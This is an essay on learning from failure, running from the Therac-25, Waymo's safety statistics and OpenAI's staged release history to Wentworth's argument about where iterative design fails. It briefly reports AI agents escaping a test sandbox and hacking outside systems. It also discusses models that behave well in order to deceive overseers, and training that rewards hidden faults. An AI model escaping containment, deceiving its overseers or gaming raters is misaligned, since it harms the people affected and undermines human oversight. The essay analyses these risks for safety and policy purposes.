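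A developer can investigate a failure, make a repair and still leave the danger in place. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, and Clark Turner reconstructed the history in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). After an overdose in Ontario, the manufacturer couldn't reproduce the fault, suspected a small switch, redesigned that part and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. Two later overdoses in Texas came from a timing error that appeared only when the operator corrected a typing mistake quickly, and another in Washington State happened when a counter rolled over to zero and made the software skip a check.

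An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same timing error, but it hurt nobody because separate hardware stopped the beam. The manufacturer left that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Fixing the switch, the timing error and the counter one by one would still have left the Therac-25 with nothing outside its software to make an overdose impossible.

Leveson built a general theory on cases like this in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). It treats an accident as a failure of control, rather than as a chain of events that begins with a broken part or a human error. A safe system has constraints on its behaviour, for example that the beam must never fire at full power unless the right equipment is in its path. A program, an operator, a manager or a regulator has to enforce each constraint. To do so, they rely on a picture of what the system is doing and need feedback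 to keep it accurate. Accidents happen when the picture is wrong, when a command comes too late or stops too soon, or when nobody is responsible for the constraint.

On this view, a system can fail even when every part works. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because sensors in its legs registered the jolt of the legs unfolding, and the software treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs, sensors and software all met their specifications, so replacing any of them with a more reliable copy would not have prevented the crash.

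An analysis based on the theory can still miss hazards that nobody thought of. The evidence for the theory is mainly case studies and comparisons in which analysts using Leveson's method find more hazards in the same design. Showing that the method leads to fewer accidents is much harder. Still, her account of repeated accidents is persuasive, and it means that a developer who wants to learn from a failure has to ask both which part went wrong and why nothing stopped it.

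### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a system runs n times without a failure. The true failure rate may still be above zero, and simple arithmetic shows how far above. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record this long would occur only 5 percent of the time:

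(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

A drug trial with 3,000 patients and no deaths from the drug can rule out a death rate above one in 1,000, but not a rate of one in 10,000, which would mean 100 deaths among a million patients. A manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to show by flying alone that an aircraft meets the aviation limit of one such failure in a billion hours.

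Driverless cars fall between these cases. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, estimated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Measured against the 2013 American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own.

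This was the easiest case. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, and the developer wanted an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Safer cars have fewer fatal crashes, so it takes longer to estimate their fatality rate with a given precision. More common harms are much easier to test. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury, or two months of driving, would be enough to show that the cars matched the human rate of reported injuries.

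The arithmetic also works only if the car and the way it is used stay the same, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini pointed out while agreeing with RAND's conclusion (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). A developer who updates the software every few weeks can't simply add miles driven on the old version to miles driven on the new one.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and would also need simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and focused tests of hardware and software. They expected uncertainty to remain even then, so they wanted pilot studies before widespread use, and regulations that officials would revise on a schedule as evidence came in. Their result is a problem for both strategies. Regulators can't demand statistical proof of a low death rate before release, because nobody can supply it, and developers can't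 cite a few million trouble-free miles as evidence about deaths.

### The cost of waiting

A year later, in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Kalra and another RAND researcher, David Groves, estimated how many lives would be lost by waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars. They modelled 500 possible futures, varying how fast the cars improve, how fast people adopt them, and how safe ordinary cars become. In one comparison, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than the average driver, and become about 90 percent safer by 2035. They save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If regulators instead hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, the cars save 580,000. Early release saved more lives in the long run in every future they examined, and in most of them it also saved more in the short run.

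The result follows largely from assuming that the cars are already better than human drivers when they go on sale, so every mile they drive in a person's place is a gain, and that driving makes them improve faster. For products that meet both conditions, the case against waiting is very strong. But a regulator has to know that the cars are 10 percent safer. Showing this would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by the same formula that gave 11 billion for a 20 percent improvement. Kalra recognised this problem and said it was still an open question how to find out how safe the cars are before people use them widely.

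Kalra also thought that the best policy probably lay somewhere between the two extremes, because a crash could turn the public against even a fairly safe car and halt the whole industry. Something like this later happened to one company. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just hit, and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had withheld information about the dragging, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year. (Kalra's husband ran a company that was developing driverless vehicles, which RAND disclosed, adding that it had no influence on the work.)

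### What the fleets have recorded since

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, expanded in stages rather than following either policy in that comparison. It started with trained drivers behind the wheel, opened a driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, and added San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin over the next four years. Before releasing a new version, it checks the system's performance against acceptance criteria and makes a safety case.

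In figures released in September 2026, Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Compared with people driving the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 93 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. They had 95 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, or about three where human drivers would have had 58, a gap too large for chance to plausibly explain.

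Waymo produced these figures itself, though from crash reports that other researchers can check. The comparison covers city streets but not motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the American road safety institute IIHS, found a smaller but still large benefit over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. After removing duplicate reports and scrapes that no ordinary driver would report to the police, the institute found 68 percent fewer crashes than for human drivers and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. Counting all the remaining crashes, the rate was only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

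The institute could do this only for Waymo, because no other company published its mileage. It counted 50 Cruise crashes of the kind people would typically have reported, but it couldn't tell whether that was a lot without knowing how far the cars had driven. The institute's president said the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Nobody can yet say with confidence whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles from the RAND study, but that figure applied to a fleet with no fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The human rate counts deaths regardless of blame, so a fair comparison has to include that one. At the national rate, human drivers would have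 had about three deaths over the same distance, and a difference of one or two from such a small number could easily be luck. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. It also pools many versions of its software, because dividing up the miles would weaken the statistics, so the record is better evidence for the company's general approach than for its current version.

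A good average safety record can also hide a specific fault that the developer has trouble fixing. In October 2025 American regulators began investigating reports that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses. The school district in Austin documented 19 violations. In one, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo finished updating the software on more than 3,000 cars by mid-November 2025 and filed a recall in December.

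In November 2026 the regulators opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*), so a later change may have fixed the problem. Its recall filing mentioned no collisions (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*). These near misses were easy to learn from, since the rule is clear and buses carry cameras that record violations, yet the first repair appears to have been inadequate. The fault was also in thousands of cars at once, whereas a careless human driver endangers only the people near one car.

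### What carries over to AI

Nobody can work out all the effects of a drug or an AI system from its design, so both need trials to discover what they do to people. But a drug stays the same after approval, and the regulator approves it for stated uses, whereas a chatbot's developer may replace the model within months, and its users decide whether to ask about salt or chest pain. OpenBSD became safer because people kept removing flaws from the same old code. A newly trained model doesn't automatically keep the repairs made to earlier models, so its developer has to test again for every fault those repairs removed.

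Chatbot developers can accumulate trials much faster than carmakers. A service that answers 40 million questions a day passes RAND's 275 million in a week. But the 3/n rule works only if every failure is counted, and a developer can count only those that somebody notices. Fatal crashes rarely go unnoticed, whereas the man who ate bromide was ill for weeks before anyone suspected the cause. If a developer learns of only one failure in every 100, a record with no known failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 300/n instead of 3/n. Nobody knows the detection rate for most harms from chatbots, so the limit for those harms can't be calculated.

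Chatbot use also has no good equivalent of the mile driven. Researchers could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers by their crashes per mile on the same streets. To judge a chatbot's medical advice the same way, they would need to know how many people asked for it, what those people then did, and what they would have done without it.

Aviation's method of building a reliable whole from unreliable parts also carries over badly to AI, because it needs parts that fail independently. If a developer uses one language model to check another, and both were trained on much the same text, they may both miss the same mistake about bromide, in which case the second check adds little.

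Bostrom's objection to relying on past disasters applies here too, because even after thalidomide, doctors, regulators and drug companies were still able to change how they worked.

Airlines and AI developers both keep detailed records, and a chat log can be as useful to an investigator as a flight recorder. But after an air crash, an independent agency takes charge of the recorder, questions everyone involved and publishes its findings, so every airline learns from the accident. After most AI failures, the developer holds the logs, investigates itself and decides how much to publish. Some people have proposed an aviation-style regulator for AI partly for this reason. Without one, a company can warn its own staff about a danger that its competitors haven't heard of, as United did six weeks before the TWA crash.

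## How OpenAI came to release models in order to learn, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI is the developer most closely associated with iterative deployment, but its first famous release decision was to hold a model back. Nearly eight years later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, described contact with the real world as the only known way to make AI safe. Both the company's position and its reasons changed over a handful of releases.

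### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening passage for a page or so. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and published a version less than a tenth of that size. It called this an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It also conceded that other researchers could build the same thing, so a delay would at best limit how many did so at first.

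Many researchers scorned the decision. François Chollet, who created the Keras machine-learning library, called it fear-mongering and a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*. The online magazine The Gradient ran an open letter urging OpenAI to release everything. It also ran a defence, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that AI research can continue in the long run only if researchers consider how people will misuse the models they release.

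In May OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" and published a version with 355 million parameters, followed by one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it gave the larger versions to outside partners for research.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that, between these stages, OpenAI staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate movements. Staff found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but those people didn't seem to know enough about machine learning to do much, and nobody appeared to be writing code for it. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could hardly observe the most capable potential abusers, such as state-sponsored hacking groups, and they knew that several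 governments had experimented with the model.

OpenAI's partners tested how GPT-2 could be misused. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University showed people news articles written by GPT-2, after a human had picked the better samples. In one group, 72 percent found them credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, trained the model further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and it produced passable propaganda for each ideology.

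OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the full model with about 95 percent accuracy, but when machine-written text is rare, a detector that accurate still produces mostly false alarms. If a machine wrote one in every 100 posts on a forum and the detector erred 5 percent of the time in either direction, then out of 10,000 posts it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900. About five in six flagged posts would be written by people. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need at least 99.9 percent accuracy. Because nobody could reliably identify the model's text outside tests, OpenAI's finding of no strong evidence of misuse rested mostly on what people said in public.

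In August OpenAI had said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million version, might stop it from releasing the full model. It released the full model despite the Middlebury result. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the company gave as one reason that the full model was barely more convincing than the version already in circulation. In a survey by the Cornell researchers, participants gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the one from May. Other groups had also released larger models by then.

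This reasoning was sensible for GPT-2, but it is risky as a habit. The last step added 0.19 points, while the last two steps together added 0.84. If a developer compares each model only with the previous one, a series of increases that each look small can add up to a large one.

Unlike OpenAI's later limited releases, the stages increased the strength of the model rather than the number of users, and OpenAI published the weights at every stage. If spammers had started using the August version in September, the company could have cancelled the November release, but it couldn't have recalled the August one. In 2022, Stability AI offered access to its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own computers before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that somebody leaked the weights after 12 days.

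### GPT-3: access that OpenAI could withdraw

OpenAI kept the weights private for GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. From June 2020, developers and researchers could use an application programming interface (API) to send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and receive its reply. The company started with a private beta, reviewed what customers wanted to build, and capped how much text they could generate. The API let OpenAI look at what people were doing with the model and cut off anyone who broke the rules, whereas with GPT-2 it had searched forums for hints of misuse.

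The API was also OpenAI's first commercial product. It let the company both monitor its customers and charge them, so we can't tell from the choice of an API which motive mattered more.

The lessons OpenAI drew from this are the best evidence for its later doctrine. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, and seven colleagues compared the abuses they had feared with the ones they found. They had prepared mainly for influence operations, in which a government or political group floods the internet with misleading text. For Codex, a related model that writes code, they had also worried about malware. But they caught hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. They hadn't anticipated some of these uses at all, and hadn't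 expected others to be so common.

OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's replies because propagandists had previously written long misleading articles by hand. It then let a few customers generate longer texts in a pilot, and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. Brundage and colleagues came to think that short posts that boost misleading content might be the greater danger. OpenAI changed its detection methods in response. It built software to recognise sexual content, hate speech and other material that broke its rules, and used the same software to filter the training data for later models.

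That last repair shows how a choice made before release can limit what a developer can fix later. OpenAI thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, so it filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have for a product. By the time customers were using the model, the remaining toxic text had already shaped its weights.

The 2022 report is convincing about the limits of foresight, but less so about how common each kind of misuse was. It contains no figures, although Brundage and colleagues were looking for ways to publish some. OpenAI may have found more people acting out racist fantasies in the API than influence operations partly because they were easier to find. They make little effort to hide what they are doing, whereas a competent influence operation looks like ordinary copywriting.

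The report also supports a narrower policy than the one OpenAI later followed. The company learned about medical spam and reply lengths without giving the model to everyone at once. It admitted customers gradually, reviewed their projects and monitored their use. It dropped the waitlist only shortly before publishing the report, when it felt more confident that it could detect misuse.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4: release at scale

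On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public as a free "research preview". More than a million people signed up within five days. Developers had needed a project to use GPT-3, but people could use ChatGPT just to ask questions, and OpenAI did not review the topics in advance.

The company did learn from this. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI said that answers users had flagged as wrong were a main source of data for making its next model, GPT-4, more accurate. It said GPT-4 was 40 percent more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content. But users flag only the mistakes they recognise, and the man who replaced his table salt with bromide had no reason to flag anything.

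GPT-4 had finished training months before ChatGPT appeared. According to the model's system card, a document about its risks and safeguards, OpenAI began preparing it for release in early August 2022. The company spent the months before the March 2023 launch testing GPT-4 with outside experts, training it to refuse certain requests, and building systems to monitor its use. The public therefore used a weaker model while OpenAI was still working on the stronger one, much as had happened with GPT-2.

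OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. This improvement is relative, so if GPT-3.5 had complied with 50 of every 100 such requests, GPT-4 would still have complied with nine. OpenAI didn't say what result would have led it to wait longer. Its system card described the launch as a balance between reducing risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment, which left the company to decide how much weight to give each.

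At first, ordinary users could get GPT-4 in ChatGPT only with a paid subscription. This kept the early group smaller, but it selected people by willingness to pay, which has little to do with how much harm they might do or suffer.

### The argument in four premises

OpenAI set out its reasons for iterative deployment in the 2023 statement and again in *How we think about safety and alignment* in 2025. Together they amount to this argument:

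1. A laboratory cannot foresee all the ways in which people will use or abuse a system.
2. AI improves gradually, so developers learn how to make the next system safe from the current one.
3. Society needs time to adapt to AI, and people adapt by living with it.
4. AI does people a great deal of good, and they shouldn't have to wait for it without a strong reason.

OpenAI concludes that it should release increasingly capable systems in steps, with safeguards, and use what it learns from each release to improve the next.

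The experience with GPT-3 supports the claim that laboratories can't foresee everything. It shows that some outsiders have to use a system before its developer can understand it, but not how many outsiders are needed or how soon they need access.

The argument depends more on the claim that progress is gradual, which OpenAI added explicitly only in 2025. It wrote that it once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, to arrive in a single leap. A developer who expects a leap can prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than they need, while one who expects a series of small improvements can learn from each system as it comes. This is why the company holds that deployment aids safety. Yet OpenAI concedes in the same statement that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive"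 for later ones.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made this point in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ a lot from their predecessors. Waymo faces a small version of this problem when it adds up miles driven on different versions of its software. Even if models become more useful at a steady rate, their dangers may not rise steadily. For example, a model may be harmless on its own if it can complete 90 percent of the steps in a cyberattack, but not if it can complete all of them.

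OpenAI has cited society's need for time to adapt both as a reason to withhold models and as a reason to release them. In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues argued for holding GPT-2 back so that researchers could work on defences and the public could learn to distrust what it reads. By 2023 the company was arguing for release, because people who have used AI can take a better-informed part in decisions about it. Both arguments can be right, but they depend on the interval between releases. If a stronger model arrives before people have got used to the last one, early release gives them more to adapt to without giving them more time.

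Altman has since acknowledged that people adapt more slowly than he expected. When GPT-4 came out, he thought it would quickly overturn the software industry, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026), a Chinese transcript of an August 2026 interview. Instead, companies kept buying from the same suppliers and people kept working in the same way. He was somewhat glad, because slow adaptation makes the transition smoother. It also means that a developer may see little of a model's effect on society before the next model replaces it.

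Wildavsky and the RAND researchers had already shown that people can die when a technology is delayed. But the RAND comparison assumed that driverless cars were safer than human drivers when they went on sale. A chatbot developer who makes the same argument has to show that the product already does more good than harm, including to the people who bear the harm. OpenAI's two statements give examples of benefits but don't weigh them against the harms.

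### Exceptions to the rule

The four premises don't rule out a failure so bad that nobody could repair it. OpenAI deals with this possibility by making exceptions. In 2023 it wrote that it might sometimes need longer than the six months it had spent on GPT-4. In a 2024 safety update, it said it wouldn't release a new model that scored above "Medium" under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, until safeguards had brought the score down.

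The 2025 statement goes further, saying that a model's risks might become unacceptable despite its benefits. OpenAI might then limit the model to trusted users or secure settings, or keep it and release only what it had produced. For example, a drug company could sell a medicine designed by an AI system that no one outside the laboratory had used. By 2026, OpenAI was asking potential clients to apply for "trusted partner" status before they could use some of its models, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI co-founder warns AI models are becoming harder to control*.

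These exceptions bring OpenAI much closer to safety by design than its slogans suggest. They depend on tests before release, because the company has to recognise that a model is dangerous before it can decide to restrict it. OpenAI therefore relies most on foresight where a mistake would be worst, even though it justified its general policy by arguing that foresight is limited.

### Brundage's objection

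The 2025 statement cites GPT-2 as an example of the old way of thinking, in which a developer who expects a sudden leap treats weak systems with "outsized caution". Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, objected publicly in March 2025. Nolan reports that he wrote that the company had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He added that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution, and that none of this caution had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

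The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account. OpenAI justified the delay by pointing to spam, impersonation and fake news, all of which a modest language model might produce. Solaiman and colleagues described releasing, watching and releasing again. But the February announcement was vaguer than Brundage's account. OpenAI promised a discussion in six months, and did not set out the plan for further stages until May.

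OpenAI's version also has some basis. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that if researchers ever built AGI, they would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. So the company was rehearsing for AGI. But Clark's remark doesn't imply a sudden leap, since somebody who expects AGI to arrive gradually can rehearse for it too. Brundage also has a personal interest in how people remember the episode, since he helped run it.

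The disagreement matters because each side draws a different lesson for the next model. If GPT-2 was a false alarm, people who warn about a new model have to convince others who remember it. If it was a successful staged release, OpenAI spent nine months gathering evidence, found little misuse, and released the full model, as a careful developer should. The harmless outcome is then no reason to be less careful next time.

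Brundage thought the 2025 statement set up a burden of proof in which the company would "just keep shipping" unless critics had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

OpenAI doesn't state such a rule, and elsewhere in the text it says that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised. Brundage inferred the attitude from how the company told its own history, and he hedged the charge with "It feels as if". But he was right that GPT-2's record can't show that caution was unnecessary in February 2019, because OpenAI obtained the reassuring evidence during the delay. A reassuring answer doesn't show that it was foolish to check, as when physicists checked whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

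Other critics went further than Brundage. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said that no other industry would be allowed to do it. The claim about other industries is too strong, because software companies have long shipped products and patched them later. A fair criticism is that OpenAI's users, unlike patients in a drug trial, haven't agreed to take part in an experiment with a doctor watching over them.

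### Altman's position in late 2026

In September 2026, Altman said that the world was right to fear the power of AI and that a company's safety measures shouldn't depend on what its rivals do (Constantin, 2026, *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*). The following month, a Politico podcast asked him how his view of new rules differed from that of Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic. According to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he answered that the world should accept some bad things for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He wouldn't give those up even for a guarantee of no scams and no major hacks. He said people should "accept bounded risks, accept risks that we understand", but not "the really catastrophic risk".

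This is close to Wildavsky's 1979 view and has the same difficulty. OpenAI says it has to release models because it can't foresee what people will do with them, but Altman wants to take only risks that people understand. These positions are consistent if a developer can know how bad the worst failure could be without knowing which failures will occur. That was roughly OpenAI's situation in 2020. It didn't foresee the medical spam, but it had good reason to think that a text generator with usage limits wouldn't cause a catastrophe.

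A developer can defend release on those terms if it has good evidence about the worst case, but that evidence is harder to get with recent models. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AI developers were struggling to measure everything their models could do (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Without such measurements, developers can't be confident that a model's risks are bounded.

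Altman and Brockman spoke again on 18 November, at the New York Times' DealBook Summit. The fullest account of Altman's remarks on deployment is 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times' reporting. He described the summer's break-ins as learning experiences and said that the only way OpenAI knows to make the technology safe is to confront reality. If the translation is faithful, this is a much stronger claim than the company made in 2023, when it called learning from real-world use "a critical component" of safety. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own tests before release, or with its recent announcement that it was bringing in independent researchers to evaluate its models.

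The break-ins are a strange example of the policy, because OpenAI had not deployed those models to the public and the agents reached outside systems by escaping from a test. OpenAI learned something from this contact with reality, but it hadn't planned it, and the companies whose systems the agents entered hadn't agreed to it.

At the same event, Brockman said that models were now capable enough to force the company to think about safety, security and alignment, which he called a new situation. This fits poorly with a doctrine of gradual progress, under which each model should have prepared the company for the next. Katz (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* that Altman criticised the race between AI companies and said that "more caution, not less caution, is warranted". He didn't say how much more caution he wanted, or which releases it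 would delay.

### Profit and power

OpenAI makes money by releasing models, so the theory that release makes them safer is convenient for it. Commercial pressure on the company has also grown. By August 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in annualised revenue and private valuation, according to iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026), and at the DealBook Summit Altman confirmed that OpenAI planned to go public at some point. Brockman's stake is worth at least $30 billion, though Altman has none. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman insisted that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. But when Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of AI, left in 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

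Safety work is sometimes also profitable. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2022 that customers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow people's intentions as part of its alignment research. They also warned that safety and profit wouldn't always align, because more powerful systems may take longer to evaluate and the developer loses sales in the meantime. OpenAI gave up sales when it held a finished GPT-4 for half a year, and it gives up some customers by restricting models to trusted partners. Its commercial interest doesn't make the argument for iterative deployment false, but the company decides for itself when the evidence is good enough, so outsiders have reason to be suspicious whenever a close decision favours release.

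The needs of learning and revenue also diverge as the number of users grows. In the earlier example of a failure that affects one user in 100,000 on any given day, a developer with a million users can expect ten cases a day, which is enough to find and study the problem if anyone reports it. With 100 million users, it can expect 1,000 a day, but it learns little more from the extra 990. Wider release also exposes rarer failures, so growth has some safety value, but a developer who wanted only to learn would often pause at a million users.

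Altman's other argument for release is that keeping AI inside the laboratory would concentrate power. In The VC Corner's *Sam Altman's 10 Rules for the AI Era*, a summary of a talk at a conference held by the payments company Stripe, he recalls that most people in the field opposed iterative public deployment. He also stresses that it is important to avoid concentrating power. In the October interview, he added that overly strict limits could also go "horribly wrong" by shutting people out of the power and control over the future they ought to have.

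A company that kept the strongest AI for itself would pose a serious danger, because it could use that AI to outdo everyone else in business or politics, and outsiders would struggle to find out what the AI could do. Ramaswamy and colleagues found the problem with asthma in ChatGPT Health because they could use the product.

But the way OpenAI releases models spreads the use of AI much more than control over it. The company still holds the weights of its strongest models, sets the price and the rules, and can cut off any customer. It also has the next model before anyone else. In September 2026 Altman told Axios (2026) that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon, so the models available to the public were already some way behind OpenAI's own. Publishing the weights would share control more widely, but nobody could then withdraw the model if it proved dangerous.

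There are also options between keeping a model secret and releasing it to everyone. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report from Stanford University, proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access during a staged release. Outside auditors could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would deny them access to the next model. Such a board would have let outsiders examine GPT-4 during the six months when OpenAI was choosing its own testers.

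## The argument that some failures leave no second try

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment assumes that a developer will notice each failure and still be around to fix it. Bostrom argued in 2002 that nobody can learn from a disaster that leaves no survivors. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth used a similar argument to advise people on what to work on.

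### Why Wentworth starts where repair fails

Wentworth accepts that trial and error works in most technical fields. If trial and error is enough to align AI, he argues, people will probably survive because they will see the problems and fix them. So if AI does kill everyone, the most likely reason is that trial and error failed. He concludes that anyone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on the cases where it fails.

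This argument is about where effort does the most good. By the same reasoning, a city whose fire brigade puts out nearly every house fire might spend its next grant on protecting towers that the ladders can't reach. Wentworth also believes that the cycle will fail with AI, but this argument doesn't show that, so he needs separate reasons for it.

### How the cycle breaks

Two of Wentworth's reasons were already familiar to his readers. A model's abilities might jump so suddenly that its developer has to get the design right without first practising on the new dangers. Or a model with unintended aims might behave well to deceive people, who would then learn nothing by watching it. He spent most of the essay on more ordinary failures.

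Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers for every change that reduces the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers soon stop the program from reporting errors. The executive sees steady improvement, but the program still fails and customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the part of post-training that rewards replies human raters prefer, has the same effect. Training makes a bad reply rarer if the raters recognise it as bad, but rewards it if they mistake it for a good one. The remaining faults are the ones people are worst at noticing. A rater with no medical training might well have approved of a reply that suggested bromide.

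Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods for this reason, which is too harsh. Users still benefit when it removes faults that raters can recognise. Whether it fixes more faults than it hides depends on how good the raters are and whether the developer has other ways to look for faults. Wentworth also considers the objection that companies have always rewarded people for hiding problems, yet humanity is still here. He answers that with twentieth-century technology, it was hard to wipe out humanity even by mistake.

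Sometimes people miss a danger that nobody is hiding because they don't know what to look for. Suppose somebody asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that fits in a garage. The generator passes every trial, because the builder is measuring only electricity. The builder publishes the plans, and soon the world has clean power. The builder never asked the model whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, although it would have answered yes. People discover the danger only when somebody builds the bomb, and by then the plans are widely available.

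One objection is that the builder could have asked another AI system which questions to ask. Wentworth answers with the example of a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder out of manure, coal and brimstone. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says that making it is a ritual that lets the enemy see from afar. The lord knows too little to judge between them. But he could find out fairly safely which is right by burning a pinch of the powder, which weakens the example. The argument works only for dangers that don't appear on a small scale.

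Leaded petrol is a real case of a slow danger. Lead made engines run more smoothly, and Wentworth argues that no laboratory test could have revealed the harm to people, because a test would have had to run for decades on a large population. The history only partly supports him, because some people did know what to look for. Several workers who made the additive died in 1924, and doctors warned the following year that exhaust fumes might slowly poison the public. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General examined about 250 drivers and garage workers over a few months, found no good grounds for a ban, and asked for longer studies. The government left most of that research to the industry. The short study missed the harm, as Wentworth would expect, but the government could have acted much sooner if it had paid for the longer ones.

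His last example comes from Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF. A system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping those that work. It can't use the same method to learn to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because Bob would also say he was convinced if the system had manipulated him. Wentworth thinks alignment is mostly a task of the second kind, since people don't yet know exactly what they want from a very powerful AI.

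### When iteration works by degrees

Wentworth's advice treats the cycle as either working or failing. But developers can run it more or less well, and in some cases a little more of it may be enough.

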